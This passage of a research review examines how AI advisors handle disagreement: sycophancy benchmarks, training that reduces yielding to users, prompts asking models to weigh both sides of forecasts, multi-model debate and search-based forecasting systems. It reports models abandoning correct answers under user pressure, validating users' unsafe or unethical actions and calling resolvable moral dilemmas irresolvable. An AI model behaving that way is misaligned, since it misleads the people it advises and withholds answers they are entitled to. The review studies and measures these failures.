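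Counting changed answers is still a coarse measure. Suppose an advisor assigns 80% probability to a claim, then receives evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Its odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%. If a user merely objects instead, and users object 1.1 times as often when the advisor is wrong as when it is right, its probability should fall only to about 78%. Neither update has to change the advisor's answer, so a test that counts only changed answers could miss the difference. Recording the advisor's probabilities before and after the argument would capture it.

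Evidence that models respond to the quality of arguments is mixed. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models yielded less often when their first answer was right. The rebuttals that persuaded them scored slightly higher than the original arguments, by an average of 0.89 points on a 25-point scale, but another model did the grading. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges in legal disputes and found a significant effect of argument quality in less than a third of the set-ups.

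### How readily models yield

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models arguments for wrong answers, and the rate of changed answers ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. On average, longer arguments were no more persuasive than short ones. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate of changed answers for every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

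Part of the variation comes from differences between the tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark sets its own wording and number of objections, and that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion can change the result substantially. A model's percentage therefore means little unless it can be compared with that of another model that faced the same objections.

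In the most informative recent comparison, Shapira and colleagues recorded how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user, and how often they adopted the same answer from an apparently trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. On half the questions, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98% of the time. The gap was 6 points for Opus and 20 for Sonnet, so the less sycophantic model also distinguished less between good and poor support. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

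A bare objection can even improve a model's accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

Change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The objection raises accuracy when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). With up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% accuracy, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

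The objection itself may have contributed little to the gain. The models had to give their first answer as a letter, without any reasoning, so the reply to the objection was their first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to think it over might have produced the same gain. By the same formula, a model that was right 95% of the time and had the same rates of correction and abandonment would lose nearly 11 points, because it would have more correct answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

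Sycophancy about personal decisions is harder to score because there is no answer key, so researchers often compare models' responses with people's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of interpersonal advice in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. A model that resists false claims may still validate users' actions in this way. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a mechanism common to factual sycophancy, inflated praise and excessive validation of users' judgments.

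### Lowering sycophancy without making models stubborn

Simple remedies tend to suppress warranted changes of mind as well as unwarranted ones. When Shapira and colleagues added system prompts against deferring to the user, the frontier models deferred less but also followed trustworthy sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87). Lee's instruction to Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Adjusting the same model's internal activations stopped it from abandoning right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

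Training can work better if it includes examples of good updating. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in two situations. In one, the model answered correctly and the user then suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the model answered wrongly and then received a note with evidence for the right answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to the user in 70.5% of cases and updated on the note in 60.7%. Qwen3-8B yielded in only 17.1% and still updated in 53.7%, so a model can resist pressure and still learn from evidence.

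The researchers then trained the models on pairs of replies, rewarding the better one. One version only taught models to keep correct answers under pressure, and a joint version also taught them to accept good evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Lower yielding and higher updating are better.

| Questions | Yielding, pressure only | Updating, pressure only | Yielding, joint | Updating, joint |
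|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, training only to resist pressure reduced good updating far more than it reduced yielding. Joint training improved both behaviours on three of the four question sets. Its best result was on obscure facts, where accuracy without any feedback also rose by 5.6 points. Across all four models, joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B, which had the least room for improvement, accounted for three of the seven failures.

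These results are the best evidence so far that training can reduce yielding without making a model stubborn, but they cover only two of the four situations in the two-by-two test. Every note was meant to support the right answer, so a model could do well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note and distrusting bare assertions. Ma and colleagues partly checked for this by presenting the same notes as the user's own claims, and the jointly trained Llama also improved on obscure facts in that test. To show that the model had learned to weigh evidence, they would also need to test it with misleading notes, some persuasive and some flimsy.

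Other methods have the same gap or remain less tested. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user states a preference for a wrong option. Its evaluation measures how often the model picks the user's suggestion and how accurately it answers ordinary questions, but not whether it still responds to evidence. *BASIL* (2025) proposes rewarding models for changing their probabilities by the amount that Bayes' theorem requires. This is closer to AOT because it penalises changing them too little as well as too much.

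### Should an advisor be movable on questions of value?

Half of the two-by-two test cannot be applied to contested moral and political questions, because nobody can mark the model's first answer right or wrong. Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on whether models should be open-minded on such questions. They observe that users will tend to approve when a model moves toward their own view and disapprove when it moves away.

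One argument for movability is that a model's starting position has no special authority. It depends on the training text and the developer's choices, and models from different companies often share it. On 21 of the MILLSTONE issues, all five fully tested models almost always took the same side. An advisor that no argument could move would repeat that position to everyone who asked. The benchmark is named after John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that a free society depends on people listening to opposing views. A second argument is that many political positions rest partly on facts, such as whether a policy reduces crime, and a good advisor should take new facts into account.

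However, an advisor that follows whatever arguments it has just read gives power to whoever chooses those arguments. A lobby group that got its pages to the top of the search results could change the advice that thousands of people receive. The advice would also depend on how well each user argued, so a persistent user could get the advisor to agree with whatever they wanted. Some commitments are also worth keeping despite clever arguments against them. For example, a person who can't immediately rebut an argument for cruelty still has little reason to accept it.

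Baron's distinction between evidence and goals settles part of the dispute. If a car buyer puts safety first, recommending a heavier car serves that goal and isn't sycophancy. If the buyer insists that a car is safe, that is only weak evidence, and the advisor shouldn't change how it reports the crash-test results. In private decisions, the advisor can therefore accept the user's goals without yielding to pressure about the facts.

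Public questions such as abortion are harder, because the user's goals don't settle what the law should be. An advisor could refuse to answer, but Opus 4 stopped refusing as soon as it had any arguments to read. Treating every dilemma as undecidable is no better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that showing a model well-chosen examples lowered its sycophancy on moral dilemmas, but the model then called 32 of 587 dilemmas irresolvable even though they had a clear consensus answer. With randomly chosen examples, it did so for 103.

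Developers can at least require an advisor to treat both sides alike, without deciding which is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal 93% of the time when three-quarters of the arguments favoured it, but opposed removal only 59% of the time when three-quarters of the arguments were against it. The arguments against removal may have been weaker. If independent readers from both sides judged the two sets of arguments equally good, the difference would be evidence of bias.

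## Prompting models to consider the other side

Joint training made some models both firmer under pressure and more responsive to evidence, but most people who consult an AI advisor can't retrain it and can only change what they type. Many popular instructions ask for some part of AOT, such as listing reasons against the answer, and require only a longer reply. Researchers have directly tested whether such instructions improve forecasts.

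### What the instructions ask for

Some prompts have the model present both sides before it states a view, so it doesn't have to argue against itself. With a pros-and-cons prompt, the model lists reasons why an event is likely and reasons why it is unlikely. In the version of the premortem that researchers have tested most thoroughly on models, the model supposes that the event happened and explains how, then supposes that it didn't and explains why not.

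In self-criticism, the model reviews its first answer for errors and omissions, or the user asks whether it could be wrong. This is closer to AOT's search for reasons against a favoured conclusion, but it may be harder because a model is less likely to change its earlier answer when it can see it.

Debate prompts bring in a second voice. One model can write both parts, or separate models can read and criticise one another's reasoning.

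A prompt that warns against overconfidence, such as "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction," doesn't require the model to search for reasons on the other side. At best, it corrects the probability the model states.

A model responding to any of these prompts can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context, unless it can also look things up.

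### Thirty-seven prompts against a control

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran the most thorough test. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all now outdated. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed an instruction.

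The researchers took each forecast's Brier score and subtracted the score the same model got on the same question with the control prompt. They estimated each prompt's average difference with a statistical model that allows for variation between questions and between AI models. The table gives the prompts closest to AOT, the two that significantly worsened forecasts, and two others for comparison. Negative changes are improvements. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard error, about 0.0055 for every prompt. The last column shows the average distance of forecasts from 50%, which was 13.4 points with the control prompt.

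| Prompt | Change in Brier score | 95% range | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.020 to 0.002 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.019 to 0.003 | 15.4 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 | −0.018 to 0.004 | 14.7 |
| Reflect on what you overlooked | −0.005 | −0.016 to 0.006 | 14.9 |
| Criticise your answer | −0.004 | −0.015 to 0.007 | 16.5 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | −0.014 to 0.008 | 13.9 |
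| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.011 to 0.011 | 13.7 |
| Simulate a dialogue | +0.009 | −0.002 to 0.020 | 13.9 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 0.019 to 0.041 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 0.022 to 0.044 | 17.5 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.022 to 0.000 | 17.2 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | −0.017 to 0.005 | 13.8 |

After a correction for testing so many prompts, none of the 37 improved accuracy significantly.

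Even if the small gains are real, they may have little to do with considering the other side. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped at least as much as asking for pros and cons, and repeating the question did slightly better than self-criticism. The models probably answered the control prompt with only a number, so any instruction that made them write something first gave them a chance to reason. A fairer test would compare listing pros and cons with reasoning of the same length and no instruction about sides. The self-criticism prompt comes close to allowing that comparison, because it asked for an explanation at each stage and then a review. Models given that prompt scored a little worse than those asked only for step-by-step reasoning, though the difference could easily be chance.

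The prompts also raised confidence, whereas psychologists find that considering the opposite lowers it in people. Listing pros and cons, imagining success and failure, and self-criticism all moved forecasts further from 50%. Again, this is probably because models gave cautious answers when they had no room to reason, and writing out reasons led them to give more confident ones. The overconfidence warning was supposed to make forecasts more cautious, but it barely changed their average distance from 50%.

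The prompt to propose, evaluate and select did more harm than any other prompt, although it looks like good AOT practice. It told the model to generate five candidate answers with reasons, weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each, and choose the most promising. Picking one of five estimates discards any information in the other four, which averaging would keep. A prompt to generate three answers and settle on the most consistent also scored worse than the control, by 0.009, but the difference was not significant.

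The Bayesian prompt told models to start from a prior probability and revise it with each new piece of information. But the models received only the question, so they had to supply the "new" information from memory and may have counted the same vague knowledge several times. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. More extreme forecasts alone can't explain the worse scores, since step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts about as far from 50% as the propose-evaluate-select prompt did and had one of the best scores.

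### Combining the prompts that looked best

In a second study, the researchers combined instructions that had looked promising and added prompts from earlier research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. They tested 18 prompts on the same questions, using the original four models and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which are also outdated.

One compound prompt asked for a base rate, pros and cons, a premortem, alternative scenarios and the frequency of the event in 100 similar cases. It changed the Brier score by −0.009, no more than the pros and cons prompt had alone. The premortem and scenario prompts had each helped slightly in the first study, but together they changed the score by +0.004. Starting from a base rate and reasoning step by step had each changed it by −0.011, but combining them changed it by 0.000. If the first study had found real gains, at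 least some of them should have carried over to the combinations. The researchers had also picked these prompts for their success on the same 100 questions, which should have biased the results in the combinations' favor.

A longer prompt from earlier forecasting research had the model list and rate reasons for "no", do the same for "yes", and then check whether its estimate was too confident or not confident enough. This prompt covers much of AOT, and it changed the score by +0.004. The only significant result was another harmful one, from a prompt written by superforecasters. It asked for odds, then for revised odds assuming various related statements were true, and it worsened the score by 0.023.

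### How large a gain the study could have missed

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompting has a minimal to nonexistent effect on forecasting accuracy. For any single prompt, their data support a weaker conclusion. The estimate for pros and cons is −0.009 and its standard error is about 0.0055, so the 95% range is

−0.009 ± 1.96 × 0.0055, or −0.020 to 0.002

The result is therefore compatible with anything from a gain of 0.020 to a loss of 0.002. A gain of 0.020 would match the effect, on the same scale, of an hour of training on the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in the first year, but the most likely value is less than half that.

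Even a 0.009 improvement in the Brier score would be worth having if it required no extra resources. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* reports an improvement of the same size on 1,417 questions when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro, with the same prompt and research notes.

The published p-values make the evidence look weaker than it is. In the main analysis, the p-values labeled as uncorrected seem to have been corrected already. The result for pros and cons is 1.62 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, but the table lists 0.39 as the uncorrected value and 0.77 as the adjusted one. The result is still non-significant with only one correction, so the conclusion doesn't change.

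The researchers also ran a simpler analysis that ignored the grouping of forecasts by question and model. In this analysis, the gain was 0.014 from pros and cons and 0.013 from the premortem, and neither was significant after correction. Three prompts were significant after correction, and none of them involves arguing against oneself. They were starting from a base rate, imagining 100 similar cases, and naming a general principle first. Nearly every prompt, including the harmful ones, scored about 0.005 better in the simpler analysis than in the main one, so the choice of analysis changed scores about as much as most of the prompts did.

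The study would have needed about three times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.009 from a single prompt. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) ran a more precise test, which varied whether models predicted a football score before or after giving probabilities. The order changed the Brier score by −0.0008, with a range of −0.0044 to 0.0029. That rules out all but a tiny effect, though answer order has nothing to do with open-mindedness.

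The study tested whether models forecast better when told to write about both sides, but it couldn't test whether they forecast better when told to look for evidence on both sides, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that. One of the 100 questions was whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. A model without a weather forecast has no unwelcome evidence to consider, so asking it to look at both sides can hardly help. Across all prompts, the four models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

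### Asking "could you be wrong?"

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model whether it could be wrong. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried this on GPT-4o more than ten times for each of three kinds of question, and describes one conversation of each kind.

In the first example, the model had to assign words to the names Sara and John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes and that this might not be what the user wanted. The second example was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of an invented organ. GPT-4o picked an answer and justified it by analogy with real medicine, then noted after the follow-up question that the disorder appeared to be fictional. The third concerned the claim that people choose less, or less happily, when they have more options.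 The model's initial reply explained the effect and how to avoid it. The model mentioned that the effect is disputed only after the follow-up, although a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of "virtually zero".

The third example is the most useful for AOT because the follow-up produced specific evidence against the first answer, not just an admission that the model could be wrong. It shows that a model can leave out counter-evidence it has in memory, much as David Perkins's students knew opposing arguments they hadn't written down.

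But Hills chose questions on which the first answer was biased, mistaken or incomplete, and didn't measure accuracy. Nearly any answer could be wrong, so a model asked whether it could be wrong can always reply "yes" and find something to add. To know whether the question helps, a researcher would also have to ask it after sound answers and count how often the model abandons them. Comparing it with a neutral follow-up such as "tell me more" would show whether mentioning error matters. Hills suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms, which brings out less obvious biases. Repetition could also bury one serious objection under a dozen trivial ones, and the suggestion doesn't account for the extra time and computation.

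Research on people suggests that combining the first and second answers is safer than choosing between them. Hills describes an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which participants answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong, and answered again. Combining these two answers improved accuracy much more than combining a first answer with an ordinary second guess. Nobody had to decide which answer was better, so a misguided second answer did only half the harm it would have done by replacing the first.

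Self-questioning also assumes that a model can identify what its answer depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested a version of that ability on 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. They asked models to predict which factual questions their forecasts would disagree about, then ran each forecast many times and extracted the actual points of disagreement, or cruxes. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts actually differed over questions such as how much Iowa State's defence had achieved in an earlier game. The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. In the basketball test, the predicting model had read the same scouting reports used in the forecasts, so missing information doesn't explain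 the failure.

The predicted cruxes may still matter. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy assumes that it has plenty of cash, the forecasts won't disagree about its cash position, but a mistake about it would undermine them all. Self-questioning should catch such shared false assumptions, which comparing repeated runs of one model can't reveal. The study shows only that a model's list of what could change its answer is a poor guide to what makes its answers vary.

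### Debate between models

Having a model write both sides of a debate or dialogue helped little in the 37-prompt study. Using separate models might help more, because one may include facts or considerations that another leaves out.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 Metaculus questions with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Three models made independent forecasts. Each then read the other two forecasts and their reasoning, considered whether they contained good arguments it had missed, and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm instructed the models not to revise without good reason. The table compares each group's median forecast before and after this exchange.

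| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

The prompt for the first forecast already asked for a scenario leading to "yes", a scenario leading to "no", and what would have to be true for the forecast to change, so any gain from the second round was beyond what the models could achieve by considering both sides on their own. Different models gained about 0.009, while copies of one model gained nothing, as if the second round had only repeated their own views.

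The evidence for the gain is weak. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for it, and multiplying the lowest p-value by four gives 0.056. Part of the improvement could also come from averaging. If each model moves toward the other two, the group's median ends up nearer to the mean of the original forecasts, and that mean might have scored better without any discussion.

The background information didn't help either, so we can learn little from the study about sharing evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) addressed that more directly in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had GPT-5.4 mini forecast from them in several ways.

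| Method | Brier score | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Superforecaster prompt | 0.242 | 68.8% |
| Debate, same documents | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| Debate, partly different documents | 0.178 | 77.9% |

With the structured superforecaster prompt, the model picked the right side slightly more often than when it forecast directly, but its Brier score was hardly better than always saying 50%, so its probabilities must have been much too extreme. Debate over the same documents had a milder version of this problem. Many more forecasts were on the right side, but the Brier score did not improve. More elaborate reasoning seems to have helped the model choose a side but made it too sure of its choice, which is the opposite of what AOT should do.

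In the best-scoring method, three copies of the model each received the most relevant half of the documents and a different share of the rest. They then read one another's explanations and forecast again. Li and colleagues argue that agents need different evidence to learn from one another, because agents with identical evidence can only reinforce their existing views. When every agent saw all the documents, the score worsened from 0.178 to 0.193.

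However, 0.178 was a lucky result, since the same method averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The case for dividing the evidence is therefore weaker than the table suggests. The evidence that the discussion itself helps is stronger. Averaged over three runs, reading the other agents' explanations improved the score from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 0.209 to 0.204 for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

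Debate has known weaknesses that an instruction to be open-minded won't fix. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, summarise earlier findings that majority voting accounts for most of debate's apparent gains and that models grow more confident each round without becoming better calibrated. They also cite a proof that, in ordinary debate, the expected accuracy of the agents' beliefs stays the same in every round. This martingale property is a good sign in a reasoner who is taking in evidence, but here it means that exchanging arguments doesn't make the agents more accurate on average.

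Their own system is for questions without an answer key, such as those in ethics. Each agent keeps a list of claims supporting its thesis, other agents attack them, and a judge decides the exchanges. The strength of a thesis is

Strength = average strength of claims × *n*/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of claims. The formula rewards quantity. Two claims of strength 0.8 give a thesis a strength of 0.53, and adding a weaker claim of 0.6 raises it to 0.55. Each agent also tries to maximise the strength of its own thesis, which is closer to advocacy than to AOT, so the system depends on the other agents to find the faults. In the researchers' experiments, the values assigned to the judge determined the overall course of the debate. An advisor that settles moral questions by internal debate may therefore only be passing on its developer's choice of judge.

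### Current models and live evidence

Developers still write open-minded instructions into forecasting systems. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) tells the agent to weigh the drivers for and against each outcome and then ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?" It also forbids the agent to answer "uncertain", which guards against hedging. These instructions are sensible, but a good score for the whole system wouldn't show that they contributed to it.

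*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most current test of prompts. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, read the plans of economics experiments and predicted the size of the effects without access to the web. Vivalt compared the original prompt with one that asked for a structured set of similar studies and one that asked for a mixture of scenarios. Neither alternative systematically improved accuracy. The scenario prompt asks for alternatives, as AOT does, but neither prompt asks the model to argue against its estimate. These models already reason at length before answering, so an extra instruction may add less than it did for GPT-4o.

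For advisors that can search, the nearest evidence comes from Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots. Metaculus concluded from its results for the second quarter of 2025 that models matter more than prompts, because its own bots, which ran one search and a simple prompt, kept finishing near the top. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that by autumn nearly all the developers who responded were using frontier models, and that the design of the software around the model then made a much larger difference. After the spring 2026 tournament, *What AI forecasting strategy works best* advised developers to prioritize research features over reasoning features. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* quotes a developer who had added many systems, assuming they couldn't hurt, and found that the more structured ones did worse.

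These comparisons are between bots that differ in many ways, so they don't isolate the effect of a single instruction. No published test appears to give current reasoning models web access and vary only whether they must look for evidence against their first estimate. Such an instruction could change which pages the model reads as well as what it writes, so the weak results from closed-book tests don't settle whether it would work.

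## Forecasting systems that search, sample and combine

A forecasting harness can enforce some steps that a model might skip if they were only requested in a prompt. It can require the model to search before giving a probability, run several independent forecasts, and have the model do more research when those forecasts disagree. Programmers can also turn off one step at a time to measure what each contributes.

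Published accounts describe two systems with strong results. Alur, Stadie and colleagues built one at the investment firm Bridgewater and describe it in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). The company Cassi AI described its own system to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds summarise it in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

### One question in two systems

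One ForecastBench question was whether the total return on an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July. The AIA Forecaster gives such a question to ten agents, all copies of the same model (usually OpenAI's o3). Each agent works alone and chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one.

Alur and colleagues print part of one agent's reasoning. The agent calculated that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and initially put the chance of a rise at 62%. It then considered reasons the index might not rise: investors already expected a possible interest-rate cut in September, the central bank might sound stricter than they hoped, and thin summer trading and election news could push prices down. It lowered its estimate to 60%, and the index did rise.

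A supervisor model then reads all ten explanations and looks for disagreements. If one agent put the base rate at 61% and another at 75%, for example, the supervisor could look up the record. The supervisor then gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new probability only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten forecasts. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%. An average of 60% that the supervisor left unchanged, for instance, would become a published forecast of 67%.

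Cassi's system would first split the question into parts, such as what the central bank had signalled and which inflation figures were due (both invented examples). It searches for news on each part and discards pages that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a single probability. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it.

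| What AOT asks of a person | AIA Forecaster | Cassi |
|---|---|---|
| Think of what the answer depends on | No separate step | Sub-questions |
| Search before settling | Ten agents, each choosing its own searches | Searches on each part, then filtering |
| Consider other views | Ten independent forecasts | Forecasts from different models |
| Weigh disagreements | A supervisor that searches again | A model that reads the reasoning, and a check against the market price |
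| Match confidence to the evidence | A formula | No separate step |

### What each step adds

Alur and colleagues tested their system on 498 ForecastBench questions with different parts switched on or off. The table compares each version with a plain average of ten forecasts by agents that could search freely. Positive differences mean worse forecasts.

| Version | Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
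| Plain average of ten, free search | 0.1140 | |
| No search | 0.1230 | +0.0090 |
| Three searches chosen in advance | 0.1174 | +0.0034 |
| One forecast instead of ten | 0.1182 | +0.0042 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 | +0.0051 |
| A supervisor only reads the ten | 0.1168 | +0.0028 |
| A supervisor reads and searches again | 0.1125 | −0.0015 |
| Plain average, then the formula | 0.1076 | −0.0064 |

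Search matters most, but leaked information could inflate its measured benefit, because only the versions that search can benefit from leaks. The events had already happened, so the researchers had to hide later news from the agents, and some of it got through. For example, a search limited to July 2024 can return a web page that its publisher updated in 2025. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. With one open model from OpenAI, leaks affected 57% of the questions in another test set, so they call its excellent score a mirage. In the main system the effect seems small, because replacing every suspicious forecast with 50% worsened the overall score by less than 0.001.

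A live test avoids the problem. In August 2025 the researchers ran the system on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, while the market price scored 0.1111. The score without search is far worse than always answering 50% would earn, so the system must often have been confidently wrong when it lacked recent news. These markets closed unusually soon, which probably made recent news more useful than it would be for a question about next year.

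Whether the agent needs to choose each search in light of the last is less clear. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent called BLF on 400 questions and reports results on the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. Removing search lowered BLF's score by 4.6 points, and replacing step-by-step search with five simultaneous queries lowered it by 3.8. But all of the second drop came from questions about data series such as share prices. On questions from prediction platforms, which are closer to what people ask an advisor, the simultaneous queries did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

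Repeated forecasts help for a reason that has nothing to do with open-mindedness. For any set of forecasts on one question, whatever the outcome,

Average squared error of the forecasts = squared error of their mean + variance of the forecasts

The mean therefore beats a randomly chosen forecast by exactly the variance of the forecasts. The gain of 0.0042 in the table implies that the agents' forecasts typically differed from their mean by about 6.5 percentage points, the square root of 0.0042. Averaging removes that scatter even if every agent reasons badly, but it can't remove an error that all the agents share.

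Most of this gain comes from the first five forecasts, and further ones add little. A harness that always makes ten uses as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one, which breaks AOT's rule about when to stop. Competition still rewards the extra computation, though. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, prize-winning bots in the autumn 2025 tournament made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others.

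Models do worst at reconciling forecasts, the step that looks most like careful weighing. Alur and colleagues found that a supervisor that read all ten explanations and gave its own probability was less accurate than the plain average, and that it gave too much weight to outliers. Murphy also found that combining forecasts with a model was worse than averaging them. The AIA supervisor beat the average only when it could search again, which fits the view that new facts help more than further reflection. However, that version also had to keep the average unless its confidence was high, which could explain part of the improvement. The gain over the average was only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

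The explanations still seem worth reading. One of BLF's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five trials, the agent went from 50% to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then to 65% when it found that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. Several searches later, it found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and it ended at 28%. The site didn't make the change. The other four trials missed the fixed images. Averaging gives the trial that found them only a fifth of the weight, whereas a supervisor could have checked the claim and applied it to the whole forecast.

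Checking against the market price improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, about as much as search improved the AIA Forecaster's. Cassi's published account includes no test of the sub-questions, so outsiders can't tell whether splitting the question helps.

### Why a cautious average may need a push

The formula at the end of the AIA Forecaster involves no reasoning at all, yet it improved the score four times as much as the supervisor did. It is a form of Platt scaling, a standard statistical method for correcting probabilities:

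Adjusted *p* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

When *a* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid tuning it to their own test questions. This leaves a 50% forecast unchanged and turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 97% into 99.8%.

One reason to move an averaged forecast closer to 0% or 100% is that averaging can waste information. Suppose two agents start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent fact that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each should move to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone who knew both facts would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is 75%. Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and two colleagues made a similar argument in 2014. They added that random errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull an average toward the middle,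 because a forecast of 97% has little room to err upward.

If both agents found the same fact, though, 75% is correct and a push makes it worse. Ten copies of one model that read much the same news will share most of their evidence, so the better argument for a push in their case is that the individual forecasts are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues report that models often give about 60% when 85% would be right, probably because developers train them on human approval, and that changing the prompt did little to fix this.

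Further doubt would make such a forecast worse. If the event happens 85% of the time, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.19. The formula raises the forecast to 67%, which improves the score to 0.16. An instruction to think of one more thing that could go wrong might lower it to 55%, which scores 0.22. The agent in the bond example also moved toward doubt, ending with only reasons for the index to fall or for the good news to be already in the price. AOT requires a fair search, and looking only for reasons to be less sure is also biased.

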